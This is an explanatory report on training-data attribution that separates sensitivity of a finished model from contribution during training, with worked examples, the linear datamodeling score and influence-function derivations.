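# Model faithfulness and data faithfulness in training-data attribution

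## What training-data attribution measures

Training-data attribution explains a machine-learning model's behaviour through the data it was trained on. A method takes one piece of behaviour, such as an answer to a question, and scores every training example by its importance to that behaviour. *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes how these scores are usually read. The size of a score shows how strongly the example influences the behaviour, and the sign is positive if the example reinforces the behaviour and negative if it works against it. Engineers use the scores to look for mislabelled data and to trace the source of an error.

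An influence score can describe either how the finished model would respond to an example now or what the example did during training. The two can differ completely, and commonly used methods do not all estimate the same one.

### Training, step by step

A neural network is a long formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training starts from random weights (or from those of an earlier model) and changes them little by little. At each step, the training program takes a small batch of examples and computes the loss, a number that grows as the model's output gets further from the target. For a language model, the loss on a word is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives it. The loss is about 0.69 when the probability is 0.5 and about 0.11 when it is 0.9.

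The program then computes the gradient, which has one entry per weight: how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly. Moving the weights a short way against the gradient lowers the loss on the batch. In *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a textbook, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) give the rule for an ordinary step, which in short form is

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta_t\, g_t$$

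Here $\theta_t$ denotes the weights at step $t$, $g_t$ the gradient of the loss averaged over the batch, and $\eta_t$ the learning rate, which sets the length of the step. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved during training. The final model is the weights at the end of training, which people then use.

Many attribution methods also need the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. The gradient gives the slope at the current weights, and the Hessian gives the curvature, or how the slope changes as the weights move. Curvature matters because a small push from one example shifts the weights far where the loss is flat and hardly at all where it curves sharply. A model with a billion weights has a Hessian with $10^{18}$ entries, so practical methods approximate it.

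Each step also changes the loss on inputs outside the batch. Mucsányi and colleagues give an example in which a step on one picture of a zucchini lowers the loss on another, while a step on a similar-looking picture with a different label can raise it. By the end of training, the weights combine the effects of all these steps, and attribution has to separate them.

The trained model also depends on the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data. Training twice on the same data with different seeds produces different models.

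Suppose a language model completes "The capital of Australia is" with "Sydney". To attribute this error to training data, we first need to express it as a number. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) uses the term "measurement function" for any rule that turns a model's weights into a single number. One natural measurement is the model's loss on the word "Sydney" after that prompt. A lower loss means the model is more likely to give the false answer, so a training document that lowers the loss promotes the false claim.

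### Leaving one example out

Most of the field starts from a counterfactual: what would the measurement have been if this example had been absent? Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, write the leave-one-out score of training example $z_j$ for test input $z$ as

$$\tau(z_j, z) = L(z; \theta_{\setminus j}) - L(z; \theta)$$

where $L$ is the loss, $\theta$ comes from training on everything and $\theta_{\setminus j}$ from training on everything except $z_j$. If the loss on "Sydney" is 0.9 with a certain travel blog in the data and 1.1 without it, the blog scores +0.2. It made the false answer more likely.

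Computing leave-one-out scores directly requires retraining the model from scratch once for every training example. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, count 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data of OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. Scoring every document would therefore require 3.2 billion retrainings. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, rule out even modest amounts of retraining at this scale because a single run of pretraining (the long first phase on general text) is expensive.

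The effect of one training example is often smaller than the effect of changing the random seed, which would be a problem even with unlimited computing. Nguyen and colleagues checked this on 150 images of handwritten digits and 500 images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs. These training sets were small enough for them to train a small image network with and without each image, ten times, and they kept the last five checkpoints of every run. For each pair of training and test images, they then computed a p-value, the probability of seeing an effect at least as large as the one observed if the true effect were zero.

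With random starting weights, the p-values averaged 0.33 for the digits and 0.69 for the photographs, well above the usual threshold of 0.05. Fixing the starting weights and varying only the batches lowered the averages to 0.025 and 0.49, which made the effects detectable for the digits but mostly not for the photographs. Some pairs showed a stable effect, but they were rare. These tiny datasets probably make leave-one-out look more reliable than it would be on larger ones, because one image is a far larger share of 500 images than one document is of 3.2 billion.

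The *dattri* benchmark (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2024) compared nine fast attribution methods and found that on neural networks, none predicted leave-one-out results better than chance. Six of the nine beat chance in a test that removes many examples at once. We cannot tell from the leave-one-out failure alone whether the methods are bad or the leave-one-out results are mostly noise.

### The linear datamodeling score

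The test with many removals is the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) introduced for comparing attribution methods in *TRAK*. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, describe it as a standard metric in the field. The idea is that good scores should predict what happens when someone trains on only part of the data. The calculation goes like this:

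1. Draw a number of random subsets of the training set, all of the same size (half of the data, say).
2. Train a model from the start on each subset, preferably with several seeds, and average the measurement over the seeds.
3. For each subset, add up the attribution scores of the examples in it. The sum serves as the prediction.
4. Rank the subsets by predicted measurement and again by actual measurement, and compute the correlation between the two rankings.
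5. Do the same for many test inputs and take the average.

Adding up the scores of a group of training examples assumes that the group's effect equals the sum of its members' separate effects. Most attribution methods make this assumption.

The correlation in question is Spearman's rank correlation. It equals 1 when the two orders agree, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and lies near 0 when they are unrelated. With $M$ subsets and no ties,

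$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum d^2}{M(M^2 - 1)}$$

where $d$ is the difference between a subset's two ranks.

In an invented example, a training set has four documents, A, B, C and D, with scores 0.6, 0.3, −0.1 and −0.2. Each score is the predicted fall in the loss on "Sydney" from including that document in the training data. The predicted loss for a subset is a fixed starting value, here 2.0, minus the subset's total score. The starting value does not affect how the subsets rank.

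| Documents kept | Sum of scores | Predicted loss | Actual loss | Predicted rank | Actual rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1 | 1 |
| A, C | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2 | 3 |
| B, D | 0.1 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 3 | 2 |
| C, D | −0.3 | 2.3 | 2.4 | 4 | 4 |

The two middle subsets have swapped places, so the squared differences add up to 2 and $\rho = 1 - 12/60 = 0.8$.

Multiplying all four scores by ten leaves the result at 0.8, although the predicted loss for A and B would then be −7, which is impossible. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) makes the general point that a rank correlation does not measure whether the predicted changes have the right size. A high LDS supports the claim that removing one set of documents would raise the loss more than removing another, but it does not support any claim about how much.

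The score takes less compute than leave-one-out, but it still requires 100 to 500 trained models, according to Park and colleagues. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) used 100 subsets and trained on each one with several seeds, which would mean 500 training runs at five seeds per subset. Because the test takes so much compute, people run it on small models.

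Variance between seeds also limits how high the LDS can go. Vary and colleagues measured the ratio of the variance due to the seed to the variance due to the choice of subset. The median ratio was 3.43 for a small image network on CIFAR-10, 0.39 for the language model GPT-2 on Wikipedia text, and 0.19 for the language model BERT on a question-answering task. By their formula, a ratio of $\lambda$ with $R$ seeds per subset divides the ordinary (Pearson) correlation by $\sqrt{1 + \lambda/R}$, and the rank correlation behaves much the same. Even a perfect attribution would therefore score about 0.77 on CIFAR-10 with five seeds, and about 0.48 with one. On the BERT task with five seeds, it would score 0.98. With five seeds, an LDS of 0.5 is therefore a much better result on CIFAR-10 than on the BERT task.

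### Influence and matching text

An easier way to connect an output with training data is to search the data for text that resembles the output. *OLMoTrace* describes a system that does this for OLMo models, finding word-for-word matches between an answer and the full training data in about four and a half seconds. The paper warns users not to treat the matches as causes of the output or as evidence for it.

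*Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) gives the two relations separate names. A corroborative attribution points to a source that supports the output, whether or not the model trained on it. A contributive attribution points to training data that influenced the output. This report uses "training-data attribution" in the contributive sense. Someone tracing misinformation may well want documents that both influenced the output and state the falsehood.

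Chang and colleagues compared two ways of retrieving training passages for about 5,400 facts, using an 8-billion-weight language model and the 365 million passages of web text it was trained on. BM25 is a classical search formula that rewards shared words, and TrackStar is their own method based on gradients. BM25 was much better at finding passages that state the fact. Its mean reciprocal rank (1 if the first such passage tops the list, ½ if it comes second, and so on, averaged over facts) was 0.687, against 0.338 for TrackStar. But when they trained the finished model for a single step on a retrieved passage, passages from TrackStar raised the probability of the fact by 2.11% on average, compared with 0.83% for those from BM25.

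Passages that state a fact are often not the ones that affect the model most. In a companion test on Wikipedia sentences, even sentences labelled as containing the fact affected the model less than the sentences TrackStar selected (0.52% against 0.90%).

Among 1,592 questions that the model got wrong, TrackStar found a passage supporting the wrong answer for only 28.5%, and many of those answers were defensible (the model had called Ricky Gervais an actor where the answer key had "comedian"). Far more of the retrieved passages only partly overlapped with the question or answer. When the model mistook the French word "Présent" for English, one of the top passages was a web page that repeated that an entry was "only available in" English and other languages, but never made the false claim. The answer "Sydney" could likewise come from thousands of accurate pages that mention Sydney and Australia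 together, and a search for the false sentence would miss all of them.

### The final model, the training run and the learning algorithm

Even with text matching set aside, the question "which data caused this?" is ambiguous. Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* that the object under study depends on what the investigator can access, and may be the final model, the training run that produced it, or the training algorithm.

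For the final model, the question is how much its loss on "Sydney" would depend on whether the travel blog was in the data if the model trained a little further from its current weights. The single training step used by Chang and colleagues is a test of this kind. The question is not about the blog's role in earlier training, so it can also be asked about a page the model has never seen.

When asked about the training run, the question is what model training would have produced from the same starting weights and data order, but without the blog. The answer may be quite different from the answer for the finished model. If the blog taught the model the error early on and many later pages reinforced it, the finished model may have nothing more to learn from the blog and hardly respond to it, even though the error began there. Chang and colleagues suspect that something similar happens with very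 common facts, for which the top passages less often stated the fact in question. The model may have learned these facts early, leaving only faint gradients at the end of training. They also blame flaws in their list of facts, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

A question about the learning algorithm concerns the blog's average effect across training runs. Measuring this effect means training many models with the blog and many without, each from a fresh seed, and comparing the two groups. The blog may have tipped this one run towards "Sydney" even if it makes no difference on average because other pages have the same effect. A developer deciding whether to drop the blog before training the next model needs the average, while a user who wants to know why this model gave a false answer has more reason to care about the particular run. Ilyas and Engstrom, who argue that earlier methods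 could only predict the average, call the problem of explaining a particular run "single-model" attribution. The term refers to how that run would have turned out on different data, though it is easy to misread as referring to how the run's final weights respond.

Anyone can download the final weights of an open model from a site such as Hugging Face, but usually without the checkpoints or the means to repeat the training. Wei and colleagues write that there is then no way to "go back in time" and establish what an example contributed, so they propose measuring the model's sensitivity to the example instead.

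## Two kinds of faithfulness, defined and tested on a small example

Sensitivity is how much the result of training the finished model further would depend on whether an example is included. Contribution is how different the model would have been if the example had been missing from the start. Both have exact definitions, and a model with only two weights can show that they can give different results.

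### Sensitivity and contribution as formulas

Let $\phi(\theta)$ be the measurement on a model with weights $\theta$, $D$ the training data, and $D_{\setminus i}$ the same data without example $i$.

To find the sensitivity, someone continues training from the final weights twice, once on all the data and once on everything except example $i$, and compares the results. If $\theta^+(D, r)$ denotes the weights after further training on $D$ in random order $r$, the definition that Wei and colleagues propose is

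$$S_i = \mathbb{E}_r\big[\phi(\theta^+(D_{\setminus i}, r)) - \phi(\theta^+(D, r))\big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}_r$ is the average over random orders. The sign convention is "without minus with", so a negative value means that the example raises the measurement.

The formula compares the model trained further without the example to the model trained further on all the data, rather than to the model before further training. Training usually stops before the weights have settled, so any further training changes the model, whichever example is left out. Subtracting the result of further training on all the data removes that common change. The formula doesn't specify how long the further training should last, and Wei and colleagues list this as a question for future work.

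Contribution requires going back to the start. Let $\theta(D, s)$ be the weights at the end of a full training run with seed $s$. The run-specific contribution of example $i$ is

$$C_i(s) = \phi(\theta(D_{\setminus i}, s)) - \phi(\theta(D, s))$$

Removing an example could shift all the later ones into different batches, which would change the run for reasons unrelated to the example. Ilyas and Engstrom avoid this by multiplying each example's loss by an importance weight and setting the removed example's weight to zero. The batches stay the same, and the removed example adds nothing to its batch's gradient.

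The average contribution is the mean over seeds:

$$\bar{C}_i = \mathbb{E}_s\big[C_i(s)\big]$$

Vary and colleagues write the output of a single retraining as the expected output over seeds plus a noise term for that seed. The run-specific contribution is therefore the average contribution plus the difference between two noise terms, one from the run without the example and one from the run with it. That difference can be large in real networks.

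The same split appears in medicine, where a drug's average effect across patients can differ from its effect on one patient. *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) borrows the medical term "average treatment effect" for other changes to training, such as resetting the optimizer's stored averages of past gradients. It defines the outcome for each seed with everything else held fixed, then averages over seeds to get this effect.

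A score is model-faithful to the extent that it agrees with $S_i$. It is data-faithful to the extent that it agrees with $C_i(s)$ or $\bar{C}_i$, and anyone claiming data faithfulness should specify which.

### What each level of access allows

An investigator's access also limits which of these quantities they can compute. Wei and colleagues match each object of study (the learning algorithm, the training run or the final model) with an access setting, and all three settings include access to the training data.

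| Setting | What the investigator has besides the data | What the scores describe |
|---|---|---|
| Training algorithm available | The means to retrain on changed data | The algorithm's dependence on its data |
| Checkpoints available | Saved weights or gradients from the run, and details such as learning rates | The path of one training run |
| Final model only | The final weights | The model that people will use |

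Investigators can retrain the model only if they have the training algorithm, and retraining can measure either kind of contribution. With checkpoints alone, they can trace an example's effect along the path that training took, but they have to approximate what would have happened on another path.

The company that trained a model may also be in the final-model-only setting, because Wei and colleagues include cases where the training algorithm exists but costs too much to run again. This probably covers most questions about single training documents for the largest language models. A developer who could retrain may still want the sensitivity rather than the contribution, for example to predict how another round of training will change the current model.

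### A model with two weights

The model multiplies two input numbers by one weight each and adds the results, so its prediction is $w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$. The loss is $\tfrac12(\text{prediction} - \text{target})^2$, and its gradient is the error (prediction minus target) times the input. The step size is 1. Training starts from weights $(0, 0)$ and uses each of two examples once:

1. Example A has input $(1, 0)$ and target 2. The model predicts 0, so the error is −2 and the gradient is $(-2, 0)$. Subtracting the gradient moves the weights to $(2, 0)$.
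2. Example B has input $(0, 1)$ and target 1. The model again predicts 0, the gradient is $(0, -1)$, and the weights move to $(2, 1)$.

The measurement is the prediction for a new input, $(1, 1)$. The final model predicts 3.

The final model also predicts exactly 2 for A and 1 for B, so both gradients are zero. Further training on A, B, or both leaves the weights at $(2, 1)$, no matter how long it lasts. The sensitivity to each example is therefore 0.

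If we retrain without A, the first step leaves the weights unchanged. They end at $(0, 1)$ and the prediction is 1 instead of 3, so the run-specific contribution of A is −2. Without B, the weights end at $(2, 0)$ and the prediction is 2, so the contribution of B is −1. A perfectly model-faithful method would give both examples a score of zero, even though the whole prediction of 3 comes from them.

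The zeros arise because the model fits both examples exactly. If we halve the step size, the run ends at $(1, 0.5)$ with a prediction of 1.5, and the model does not yet fit either example exactly. Another pass over A and B brings the prediction to 2.25, while a pass over B alone brings it to 1.75. The sensitivity to A is now −0.5, and A's contribution is −1. The sensitivity to B is −0.25, and B's contribution is −0.5. Sensitivity is half the contribution for both examples, and both quantities rank A above B.

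The half-step version also shows why Wei and colleagues subtract the effect of further training on everything. Without that subtraction, leaving A out would appear to raise the prediction by 0.25, from the current 1.5 to 1.75, but that rise comes entirely from another step on B.

The gap between the two quantities therefore depends on how completely the model has learned an example. Very common facts may be an extreme case, as Chang and colleagues suspected.

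### The same weights from different starts

With a step size of 1, the step on A sets the first weight to 2, and the step on B sets the second to 1. Every run with both examples therefore ends at $(2, 1)$ and predicts 3, whatever the starting weights $(a, b)$. If A is missing, the first weight stays at $a$, the prediction is $a + 1$, and the run-specific contribution of A is $a + 1 - 3 = a - 2$. By the same reasoning, the contribution of B is $b - 1$.

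| Starting weights | Final weights | Sensitivity to A | Contribution of A | Contribution of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (2, 1) | 0 | −2 | −1 |
| (2, 1) | (2, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (3, 0) | (2, 1) | 0 | +1 | −1 |

The run that starts at $(2, 1)$ already fits both examples, so training on them doesn't change its weights. In the run that starts at $(3, 0)$, training on A lowers the first weight from 3 to 2, and removing A would raise the prediction by 1.

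All three runs share the same data and final weights, so any score computed from these alone must be the same for all three. It can therefore match at most one of the values −2, 0 and +1. A better formula would not fix this, because its inputs don't include where the run started.

*Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) defines an attribution method as a function of a test point, a training set and a trained model, and describes the output as each training example's contribution to the prediction. If "trained model" means the final weights, no function of this form can return the run-specific contribution in every run.

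The average contribution depends on how the learning algorithm sets its starting weights. If they average zero, the average contribution of A is −2. Removing A still raises the prediction in runs where $a$ exceeds 2, which is about one run in 44 if the starting weights are also normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.

We can't determine A's average contribution from the final weights either. If the first weight started at 2 on average, training would still end at $(2, 1)$, but A's average contribution would be 0. A would still matter, because removing it would make the prediction vary from run to run around an average of 3, whereas every run predicts 3 with A in the data. For this reason, *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) argues for attributing the whole distribution of outputs over training runs. It reports training examples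 that change the distribution drastically without necessarily changing its mean.

Ilyas and Engstrom point out that one can calculate the average from run-specific contributions but cannot recover those contributions from the average. For example, averaging $a - 2$ over many starts gives −2, but one cannot tell from that average whether a particular run started at 0 or at 3.

Even in real networks, which have far more weights, different training histories can lead to nearly the same weights. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) shows that training can reach nearly the same weights without a given example if the batches containing it are replaced with others that have nearly identical gradients. The paper concludes that having learned from particular data is not a property of the weights. However, someone has to search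 for such replacements. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) finds that, under mild assumptions, a randomly drawn data point almost never works as one, so two ordinary runs will hardly ever end at exactly the same weights. A weaker form of the problem remains, because if two runs with different histories end at nearly the same weights, any score that varies smoothly with the weights will be nearly the same for both.

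In some cases, the starting weights don't matter. Suppose training adds a small penalty of 0.005 times the sum of the squared weights, which pulls them towards zero, and takes steps on A and B together until the weights settle. They settle at about $(1.98, 0.99)$ from any start. Without A, only the penalty acts on the first weight, so retraining from any start and further training both take that weight to zero. Sensitivity and contribution are then both about −1.98.

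However, they agree only if the further training lasts long enough. The sensitivity to A is −0.02 after one step and −1.26 after a hundred. The loss must also have a single lowest point, which a neural network's loss generally does not have.

### Names that different authors use differently

The terminology is not settled, and "single-model" is the most confusing term. In Ilyas and Engstrom's sense, the correct single-model score for A in the run from $(0, 0)$ is its run-specific contribution, −2, which depends on the history of the run. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* uses "single model" for a way of computing scores. In its single-model experiments, the attribution method TRAK uses the final checkpoint of one model. In its multiple-model experiments, TRAK uses the final checkpoints of ten models, each trained on a different half of the data. A single-model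 TRAK score ignores the history of the run, so it cannot distinguish the run from $(0, 0)$ from the run from $(3, 0)$.

The meaning of "contribution" also varies. In *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024) object, as Ilyas and Engstrom do, that retraining on subsets measures only an average over runs. Their method instead measures how much each step of a single training run changes the loss on a validation example, divides that change among the examples in the batch, and adds up each example's shares over the run.

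In the run from $(0, 0)$, this sum attributes a rise of 2 in the two-weight model's prediction to A and a rise of 1 to B. Apart from the sign convention, these values match the run-specific contributions, because A and B train different weights, so their steps do not interact.

If the training set also contains an exact copy of A, the sum over steps no longer matches the contribution defined above. Suppose training from $(0, 0)$ uses A, then the copy, then B. The step on A moves the first weight from 0 to 2, and the step on the copy changes nothing, so the sum over steps attributes a rise of 2 to A and 0 to the copy. But if we remove A and retrain, the copy moves the weight to 2 instead and the prediction is still 3, so A's contribution is 0. The copy's contribution is also 0, although removing both lowers the prediction by 2.

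Both answers are calculated correctly. The sum over steps shows which example moved the weights, while contribution shows what would have been different without it. If a publisher's article also appears on a hundred other sites, the choice of measure could determine whether the article gets any credit.

"Training-data attribution" and "faithfulness" also have other meanings. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) present Steerling-8B, a language model from Guide Labs. Their "training data attribution" retrieves training text whose internal representation most resembles that of the output, and they state that they do not claim this text influenced the output.

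They call an attribution faithful if its scores predict what happens when someone intervenes on the model, and if training prepared the model for that kind of intervention. This report requires correct predictions in much the same way, but for different interventions. Theirs mask parts of the input or change internal variables, and leave the trained weights unchanged.

### Wrong target or poor estimate

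A score can be wrong about an example's contribution in two ways. The method may be designed to measure a different quantity, or it may be designed to measure the contribution but estimate it badly.

In the run from $(0, 0)$, a score of 0 for A is exact as a measure of sensitivity but off by 2 as a measure of contribution. A more precise Hessian or a longer calculation at the final weights would still return 0, because the sensitivity is already exact.

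Suppose instead that someone estimates the average contribution of A by retraining from random starts with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. With four starts, the estimate will typically miss the true value of −2 by about 0.5. With 400 starts, it will typically miss by about 0.05. This method estimates the right quantity, and more computing makes the estimate more accurate.

Ilyas and Engstrom give a formula that separates the two parts of the error. Let $f$ be the measurement after retraining on some changed dataset and $\hat f$ a method's prediction of it. Then

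$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f - f)^2\big] = \big(\hat f - \mathbb{E}[f]\big)^2 + \mathbb{E}\big[(f - \mathbb{E}[f])^2\big]$$

They call the first term on the right reducible error and the second irreducible. For the two-weight model without A, the prediction after retraining is $a + 1$, with mean 1 and variance 1. A method that always outputs 1 has no reducible error, but its output typically differs from the result of a particular run by about 1. Once the seed is fixed, the irreducible term is zero and the result of that run is fully predictable. The difference therefore counts as a flaw in the method only if the method was meant to predict that run rather than the average.

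A method can have both faults. One that uses only the final weights estimates sensitivity, which is the wrong quantity if the question is about contribution, and it may also estimate sensitivity badly. Wei and colleagues found that several methods did so when they compared the methods' estimates with the results of actual further training.

Rege (2026), in *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning*, argues that disagreements between papers on attribution in adaptive settings are usually about which counterfactual is under study and seldom about how good the estimates are. He asks for three choices before anyone judges accuracy:

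- the unit whose influence is in question, such as a document or one occasion on which the model trained on it
- what happens to the later training data once that unit changes
- the quantity to evaluate at the end.

The definition of contribution above implicitly makes the second choice, because it holds all other examples fixed. This is reasonable for a fixed collection of web pages, but less obviously so in reinforcement learning, where a model trains on the results of its own actions. Suppose a program chooses between two options, receives a reward, updates its preferences and chooses again. If we cancel the update from the first round, we can keep the second round as it happened, or let the changed program make a new choice and train on whatever follows.

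Rege calls keeping the later data "replay" and shows that it can give an effect with the opposite sign from the one found by letting the program choose again. With a fixed dataset, the two procedures give the same result. When models generate some of their own training data, as in much of the later training of language models, even a perfect estimate of one result can be wrong about the other.

### A similar pair of phrases for input features

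The phrases "true to the model" and "true to the data" mean something else in feature attribution, which scores the parts of an input, such as a loan applicant's income, instead of the training examples. The phrases come from *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020), which compares two versions of the Shapley value. A feature's Shapley value is the change in the model's expected output when the feature's value becomes known, averaged over all the orders in which the features could become known.

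The versions differ in how they treat unknown features. The interventional version varies them independently of the known features. It credits only features that the model uses, so it is "true to the model". The observational version gives the unknown features values that usually occur with the known ones. It is "true to the data", and it can credit a feature that the model never uses. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that the two versions coincide only when the features are independent.

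Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, leaving out body mass index. The interventional version gave body mass index no credit, while the observational version gave it some because it is correlated with features in the model.

Which version is more useful depends on the purpose. For a model of loan defaults, changing the features that the interventional version ranked highest lowered an applicant's predicted risk much faster than changing those the observational version ranked highest, since the model relied on the former. In a simulated search for the 40 genes out of 1,000 that determined a drug response, the observational version found more of the right genes. The goal there was to understand the biology, and the model used only some of a group of correlated genes. The two phrases are still used for this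 choice, for instance in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026).

Both versions vary the input of a finished model, without removing training examples or retraining. Suppose the two input features of the two-weight model are normally distributed with mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8. For the prediction of 3 at input $(1, 1)$, the interventional version assigns the features 2 and 1, and the observational version assigns them 1.6 and 1.4. Training from $(0, 0)$, $(2, 1)$ or $(3, 0)$ leads to the same final weights, so these figures stay the same. The contribution of training example A, however, is −2, 0 or +1 respectively.

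## Methods that use only the final weights

A final-checkpoint method needs only the training data and the final weights from a training run. Statisticians developed the best-known one, the influence function, in the 1970s to estimate how much a fitted model would change if one data point were missing, which this report calls the point's contribution. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought it to modern machine learning with the same aim. In neural networks, it turned out to estimate contribution poorly. How well it estimates sensitivity depends on the model and on how long the further training lasts.

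### Deriving the influence function

Suppose training has found the weights $\hat\theta$ with the lowest average loss over $n$ examples, $R(\theta) = \frac1n \sum_j L(z_j;\theta)$. Removing example $z_i$ subtracts its share, $\frac1n L(z_i;\theta)$, from this average. We can estimate how this changes the weights by subtracting $\epsilon L(z_i;\theta)$ instead, calculating how fast the minimum moves as $\epsilon$ increases from zero, and extrapolating linearly to $\epsilon = \frac1n$.

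1. At the new minimum $\theta_\epsilon$ the gradient is zero, so $\nabla R(\theta_\epsilon) - \epsilon \nabla L(z_i;\theta_\epsilon) = 0$.
2. The new minimum is close to the old one, so $\nabla R(\theta_\epsilon) \approx \nabla R(\hat\theta) + H(\theta_\epsilon - \hat\theta)$, where $H$ is the Hessian of $R$ at $\hat\theta$. The term $\nabla R(\hat\theta)$ is zero because $\hat\theta$ is a minimum.
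3. Replacing $\nabla L(z_i;\theta_\epsilon)$ by its value at $\hat\theta$ adds an error of order $\epsilon^2$, which we can ignore. This leaves $\theta_\epsilon - \hat\theta \approx \epsilon H^{-1} \nabla L(z_i;\hat\theta)$.
4. Setting $\epsilon = 1/n$ and multiplying by the gradient of the measurement turns the change in weights into a change in the measurement:

$$\phi(\theta_{\setminus i}) - \phi(\hat\theta) \approx \frac1n\, \nabla\phi(\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z_i;\hat\theta)$$

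As with $S_i$ and $C_i$, a negative value means the example raises the measurement. The gradient on the right is the example's remaining pull on the weights. The inverse Hessian converts this pull into a change in the weights, which is larger in directions where the loss is flatter. Koh and Liang describe the inverse Hessian as the "resistance" of the other training points to the removal.

One case small enough to check by hand is a model with one weight $w$ that predicts $w$ for every input, with loss $\tfrac12(w - y)^2$ and training targets 1, 2, 3 and 10. The average loss is lowest at the mean target, $w = 4$, and its Hessian is 1. The gradient for the last example is $4 - 10 = -6$, so the formula predicts that removing it changes $w$ by $-6/4 = -1.5$. The mean of the other three targets is 2, so the true change is −2. The estimate is too small because removing a quarter of the data is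 a large change. With 100 examples, the estimate would be 99% of the true value.

The formula also worked on a larger problem of the kind it was designed for. Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression on 55,000 handwritten digits and selected the 500 training images with the largest predicted influence on a misclassified test image. They removed these images one at a time, retraining the model after each removal. The predicted changes in loss on the test image closely matched the actual ones.

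### Where neural networks break the assumptions

The derivation assumes that the loss is strictly convex (bowl-shaped, with a single minimum) and that training has reached that minimum. Neural networks usually violate both assumptions. *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues, 2023) goes through the consequences one by one.

The Hessian's eigenvalues give the curvature of the loss along different directions in weight space. In a neural network most of them are near zero, and inverting the Hessian means dividing by them, so small numerical errors in flat directions become large. Some eigenvalues are also negative, which means the loss still curves downwards in those directions. The usual remedy is damping, which adds a constant $\lambda$ to every eigenvalue. But in the image network that Schioppa and colleagues trained, the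 most negative eigenvalue was about −5, and reasonable damping was around 0.0001, which is far too small to make that eigenvalue positive. Many methods therefore also replace the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton Hessian, which omits the curvature that comes from the network's outputs being nonlinear in its weights. For common losses, its eigenvalues are never negative.

The formula does not require a convex loss. Schioppa and colleagues prove that if the model is at a point where the gradient is zero and the Hessian has no zero eigenvalues, a slightly changed loss has a similar point nearby, and the formula gives its approximate position. But retraining from the start may end at a different point.

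Koh and Liang tested the formula on a convolutional network that had only 2,616 weights and had not converged, using damping of 0.01. For the 100 most influential training images, the correlation between predicted and actual changes in loss was 0.86. However, they measured the actual changes by removing each image and training for another 30,000 steps from the final weights, so their result is evidence about sensitivity.

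### Dropping or approximating the Hessian

The simplest way to avoid the Hessian is to leave it out and score each example by the dot product $\nabla\phi^\top \nabla L(z_i)$ at the final weights. This is gradient similarity, which Wei and colleagues call "Grad-Dot". A variant, "Grad-Cos", divides the dot product by the lengths of the two gradients, so it compares only their directions. Up to a constant, the dot product is how much one very small training step on the example would change the measurement.

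Leaving out the Hessian can make the scores cruder. Koh and Liang show this for a logistic regression that distinguishes ones from sevens. Pixel values are never negative, so without the Hessian every training image with the test image's label is scored as helpful and every image with the other label as harmful, but many of the images that were actually harmful had the same label as the test image.

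To keep the Hessian without storing it, Koh and Liang used iterative methods that only need its product with a vector. One of them, LiSSA, approximates the inverse by adding up many such products, each computed on a random sample of the data. EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) takes a different route:

1. It starts from the Gauss-Newton Hessian and ignores interactions between layers, which leaves one block per layer.
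2. It approximates each block by combining two much smaller matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs.
3. It then re-estimates the amount of curvature along each of the directions that these matrices define.

For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the full block has $10^{12}$ entries, while the two small matrices have two million in total. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) used EK-FAC to compute influence functions for large language models. EK-FAC makes the calculation feasible, but it still approximates the damped formula at the final weights.

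### What the formula estimates in a network

The target itself needed a better description, because the formula often disagreed with retraining. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, split the disagreement into five parts:

- **Warm-start gap.** Retraining starts from the original starting weights, while the formula describes a change near the final ones.
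- **Proximity gap.** Damping amounts to a penalty for moving away from the final weights, which ordinary training does not have.
- **Non-convergence gap.** If training stopped early, continuing without an example also includes the effect of further training alone, which the definition of sensitivity subtracts.
- **Linearization error.** The formula extends the effect of a tiny change in a straight line to a full removal.
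- **Solver error.** Practical methods only approximate the product of the inverse Hessian and the gradient.

Bae and colleagues treat the first three as differences in the question being asked and only the last two as errors. They measured all five by removing 20 random training examples, one at a time, from models for tabular data, images and text. In the neural networks, the first three dominated, and the other two were usually at least ten times smaller. All five were small for logistic regression. In a two-layer language model trained for only ten passes through the data, the non-convergence gap was the largest.

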